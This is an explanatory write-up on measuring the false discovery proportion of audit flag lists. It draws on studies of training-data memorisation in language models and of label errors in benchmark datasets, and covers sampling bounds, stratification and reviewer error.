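Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, looked for training texts that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, would reproduce. They had the model write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens. A third started from an empty prompt, a third from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from a few words of a web page. They ranked each third by six scores and took 100 passages from the top 1,000 of each ranking, which gave 18 lists of 100.

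One of four authors then searched the web for each passage and counted it as memorised if a non-trivial part of it exactly matched a web page. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers sent the company all 1,800 passages to check against the data.

Of the 1,800 flagged entries, 734 were memorised and 1,066 (59%) were false flags. The reported success rate of 33.5% suggests that two thirds were false, but it counts each of the 604 different memorised texts only once, and several scores often flagged the same passage. The table shows the number of false flags in each list of 100.

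| Score | Empty prompt | Extra randomness | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 91 | 97 | 61 |
| Perplexity compared with a medium-sized GPT-2 | 62 | 67 | 55 |
| Perplexity compared with a small GPT-2 | 59 | 58 | 42 |
| Lowest perplexity of any 50 tokens | 67 | 72 | 42 |
| Perplexity compared with the same text in lower case | 47 | 78 | 40 |
| Perplexity compared with compressed size | 41 | 54 | 33 |

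Perplexity did badly because GPT-2 also gives a high probability to phrases it repeats over and over. Such text compresses well, so comparing perplexity with compressed size removes most of it.

The real FDPs may be slightly lower than these figures. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some memorised passages, and they did not count working web addresses whose source they couldn't find.

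### Text that a model can produce without memorising it

Researchers soon replaced web searches with automatic matching. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and compared them with the training data. They found 591,475 different 50-token sequences that GPT-Neo 6B had copied.

A match proves that the text was in the training set, but a model can also complete a short passage correctly because the passage is predictable. To measure how often this happens, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it wrote the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 377 passages (7.54%). It also did so for 1.84% of passages from Wikipedia entries newer than the model.

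If the 377 passages were treated as a list of memorised texts, about 24% of the flags could be due to predictability alone. A search of the training data would have confirmed all 377. The comparison doesn't show which completions were predictable, so it gives an estimate of the FDP, not a count. When the model had to write 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single passage, which repeated text from the training data.

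Audits of books use similar comparisons. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested Llama models on books published after their training. The models reproduced only the copyright notice from one of them, a novel. The paper also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous quotes that appear on many websites.

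Cooper and colleagues paired each book in the training data with a newer one by the same author and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for memorisation. They first had to remove quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven" in a new *Hunger Games* novel, because the model had probably seen those in training. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. Only one passage passed the threshold in *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data. An audit that flagged every passage in that book as training data would be correct each time, even though the test gives evidence of memorisation for only one passage.

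A search for exact matches can also reject correct flags. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many copies of a text in which about half of the tokens had been replaced with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original text word for word. An exact search of those copies for any longer stretch of the original would have found nothing.

### Wrong labels in ten datasets

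Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten datasets used to test models. Their algorithm estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong and flags that many examples, starting with those for which a model most strongly prefers another label. Five paid online workers then judged whether each flagged example showed the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The researchers upheld a flag if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone.

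| Dataset | Flags | Checked | Upheld | False flags among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 275 | 54 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 74% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 46% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 45% |
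| Amazon (product reviews) | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 27% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 25% |
| 20news (online posts) | 93 | 93 | 82 | 12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 307 | 275 | 10% |

On average, the workers upheld 51% of the flags, but only ImageNet and IMDB were close to that average. Someone who assumed that about half the flags in a new dataset were false could be badly wrong in either direction.

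The FDP also depends on what counts as a wrong label. For 597 of the 2,916 upheld ImageNet flags, most workers saw both labels in the picture. If a label is wrong only when its object isn't in the picture, these flags are false and the FDP rises from 46% to 57%. For another 598, no answer had a majority. Counting those as false too raises the FDP to 68%.

Checking flags does not reveal errors that the algorithm missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a newer project in which people relabelled all 50,000 of these ImageNet pictures from scratch. It found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong, nearly twice the 5.8% that Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed.

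### The mathematics of checking a sample

For the two longest lists, Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample. Suppose that V of the R flags on a list are false and the auditor checks n flags drawn at random. The probability that exactly x of these are false is

P(x) = C(V, x) × C(R − V, n − x) / C(R, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest V for which the probability of finding x or fewer false flags is still above 5%.

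If the list is much longer than the sample, the binomial distribution gives almost the same answer and does not require R. Let p be the FDP. The upper limit is the value of p that solves

C(n, 0)(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, x)pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 0.05.

When none of the checked flags is false, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n = 59, this gives p = 5%. Otherwise, a spreadsheet can compute p as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

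| Flags checked | False | Upper limit on the FDP, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 16.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 12.5% |

The length of the list hardly affects the bound once the list is much longer than the sample. In the QuickDraw audit, the workers judged 630 of the 2,500 checked flags to be false, so with 95% confidence they would judge at most about 27% of all 6.8 million flags to be false.

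For short lists, the hypergeometric limit is tighter than the binomial one. If an auditor checks 50 flags from a list of 100 and finds five false, the upper limit is 17 false flags in the whole list, compared with about 20 by the binomial formula. The auditor can then remove the five known false flags, which leaves 95 flags with at most 12 false, or 13%. If none of the checked flags is false, 39 checks are enough to put the limit at five false flags in the list of 100.

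The only randomness in these calculations comes from the auditor's choice of which flags to check. The list and its errors are fixed, so the limit holds even if a shared factor made hundreds of flags wrong together. For the imaginary Method B, whose lists are either entirely correct or entirely false, checking a single flag would show which kind the auditor has.

The auditor must draw the flags to check at random, after the list is final. The auditor must also choose the number of checks in advance, because these limits aren't valid for someone who keeps checking until the result looks good. If a flag can't be checked, the auditor should count it as false and not replace it with an easier one.

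### Checking more than the top of the list

Auditors naturally look at the most suspicious examples first, and the flags on these are usually more accurate than the rest. In Guo's data, a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, misclassifies about a quarter of the 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Of those, 28% have a wrong label, so a list that flagged them all as label errors would have an FDP of 72%. The strongest suspects are the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassify, and 39% of those would be false flags. Among the other 10,600 or so, the proportion works out at about 78%. An auditor who checked only the strongest suspects would therefore underestimate the FDP of the whole list, reporting 39% instead of 72%.

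*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar decline for suspected errors in tests of language models. Many of the lower-ranked flags were on questions with no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

To check the top more closely without misjudging the whole list, an auditor can divide the list into parts, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Each stratum's result then counts in proportion to its length. Carlini and colleagues deliberately favoured the top ranks, so that half of each 100 passages came from the first 250 ranks and half from the other 750. Their best list had 33 false flags. Suppose that ten of these were in the first half and 23 in the second. The estimate for the top 1,000 would be

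0.25 × 10/50 + 0.75 × 23/50 = 39.5%,

which is higher than 33% because the lower ranks make up most of the list. For an upper limit, the auditor can calculate a limit at 97.5% confidence for each stratum, here 33.7% and 60.7%, and combine them with the same weights. The result is 54%, with 95% confidence. (This treats each half as a random sample of its ranks, which is only roughly true here.)

With strata, auditors can also make separate claims about parts of a list, such as the flags from each contributor. *VERDICT* (2026) used software to read diagrams of molecules in scientific papers and sorted the results into two tiers by reliability. A chemist who didn't know the tiers checked 200 results from each and found errors in 0.5% of the scoreable results in the upper tier and 4.2% in the lower tier. On the documents used to set up the system, the lower tier's accuracy was 24 percentage points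 worse, so the researchers could not have learned the error rate of the new results from those documents.

### Mistakes by reviewers

The limits above assume that every check is correct. Let s be the share of false flags that reviewers recognise as false, and e the share of correct flags that they wrongly reject. They will then call a share

s × FDP + e × (1 − FDP)

of the flags false. Solving for the FDP gives

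FDP = (share called false − e) / (s − e).

If reviewers recognise only 70% of false flags and never reject a correct one, five rejections in 50 checked flags imply a false discovery proportion of about 14% instead of 10%. The upper limit rises from 20% to 28%, and it rises further if the reviewers' error rates are uncertain.

A checker's mistakes can also make a list look worse than it is. Guo had one person check some of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection built from pictures a model had failed to classify. The person found wrong labels on 41% of them, and correcting for missed errors raised the estimate to 57%. If these pictures were a list of suspected label errors, the correction would lower its FDP from 59% to 43%.

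Adding reviewers doesn't always settle whether a label is wrong. Two large projects that relabelled ImageNet agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the pictures. For the labels most suspected of being wrong, one project's relabelling implies an FDP of 39% and the other's implies 31%.

AI models can check many more flags than people can, but they also make mistakes. In another part of Guo's audit, a person found wrong labels on 10% of pictures, while two AI models found them on only 4%. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked suspected wrong answers in cybersecurity tests against authoritative sources and upheld 23.8% of them. Two people then reviewed 50 of its decisions, drawn from every type of outcome. They agreed with 46, found two to be mistakes and couldn't resolve the other two. For long lists, an AI model could check every flag while people check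 enough of its decisions to estimate s and e.

### The cost of checking each kind of claim

Whether an audit can use this approach depends mostly on what it claims about the flagged examples.

| Claim | How to check one flag | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training set | Search the training data, including for close copies | Getting access to the data |
| The model memorised the text | Also compare it with similar text that the model never saw | Finding suitable unseen text |
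| The label is wrong | Ask several people | Their time, about 78,000 answers for the ten datasets |
| The example drives the output | Retrain the model with and without it | Dozens of training runs |

A stricter definition of memorisation would make the second check need as much computation as the one for drivers. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives one such definition, counterfactual memorisation, which is the average performance on a text of models trained with that text minus that of models trained without it. Comparing the text with similar unseen text instead takes less computation, but it cannot rule out that the model would have predicted this particular text without training on it.

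Checking whether flagged examples are drivers is possible but slow. With the figures used earlier for harmful answers, detecting an effect of 1 percentage point takes 32 training runs with the example and 32 without it. An auditor checking 59 flags can reuse the 32 runs on the full data for every flag, but still needs 59 × 32 + 32 = 1,920 runs. These checks can also be wrong, since the measured effect of an example whose true effect is exactly 1 point will fall below 1 point about half the time.

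An auditor checking for memorisation with access to the training data could truthfully report: "We flagged 100 texts as memorised and checked 50 of them, drawn at random. We counted a flag as correct if the text was in the training data and the model completed 50 tokens of it exactly. The model did not complete 50 tokens exactly for any of 5,000 similar texts it had never seen. Five flags failed this check. With 95% confidence, at most 17 of the 100 would fail it."
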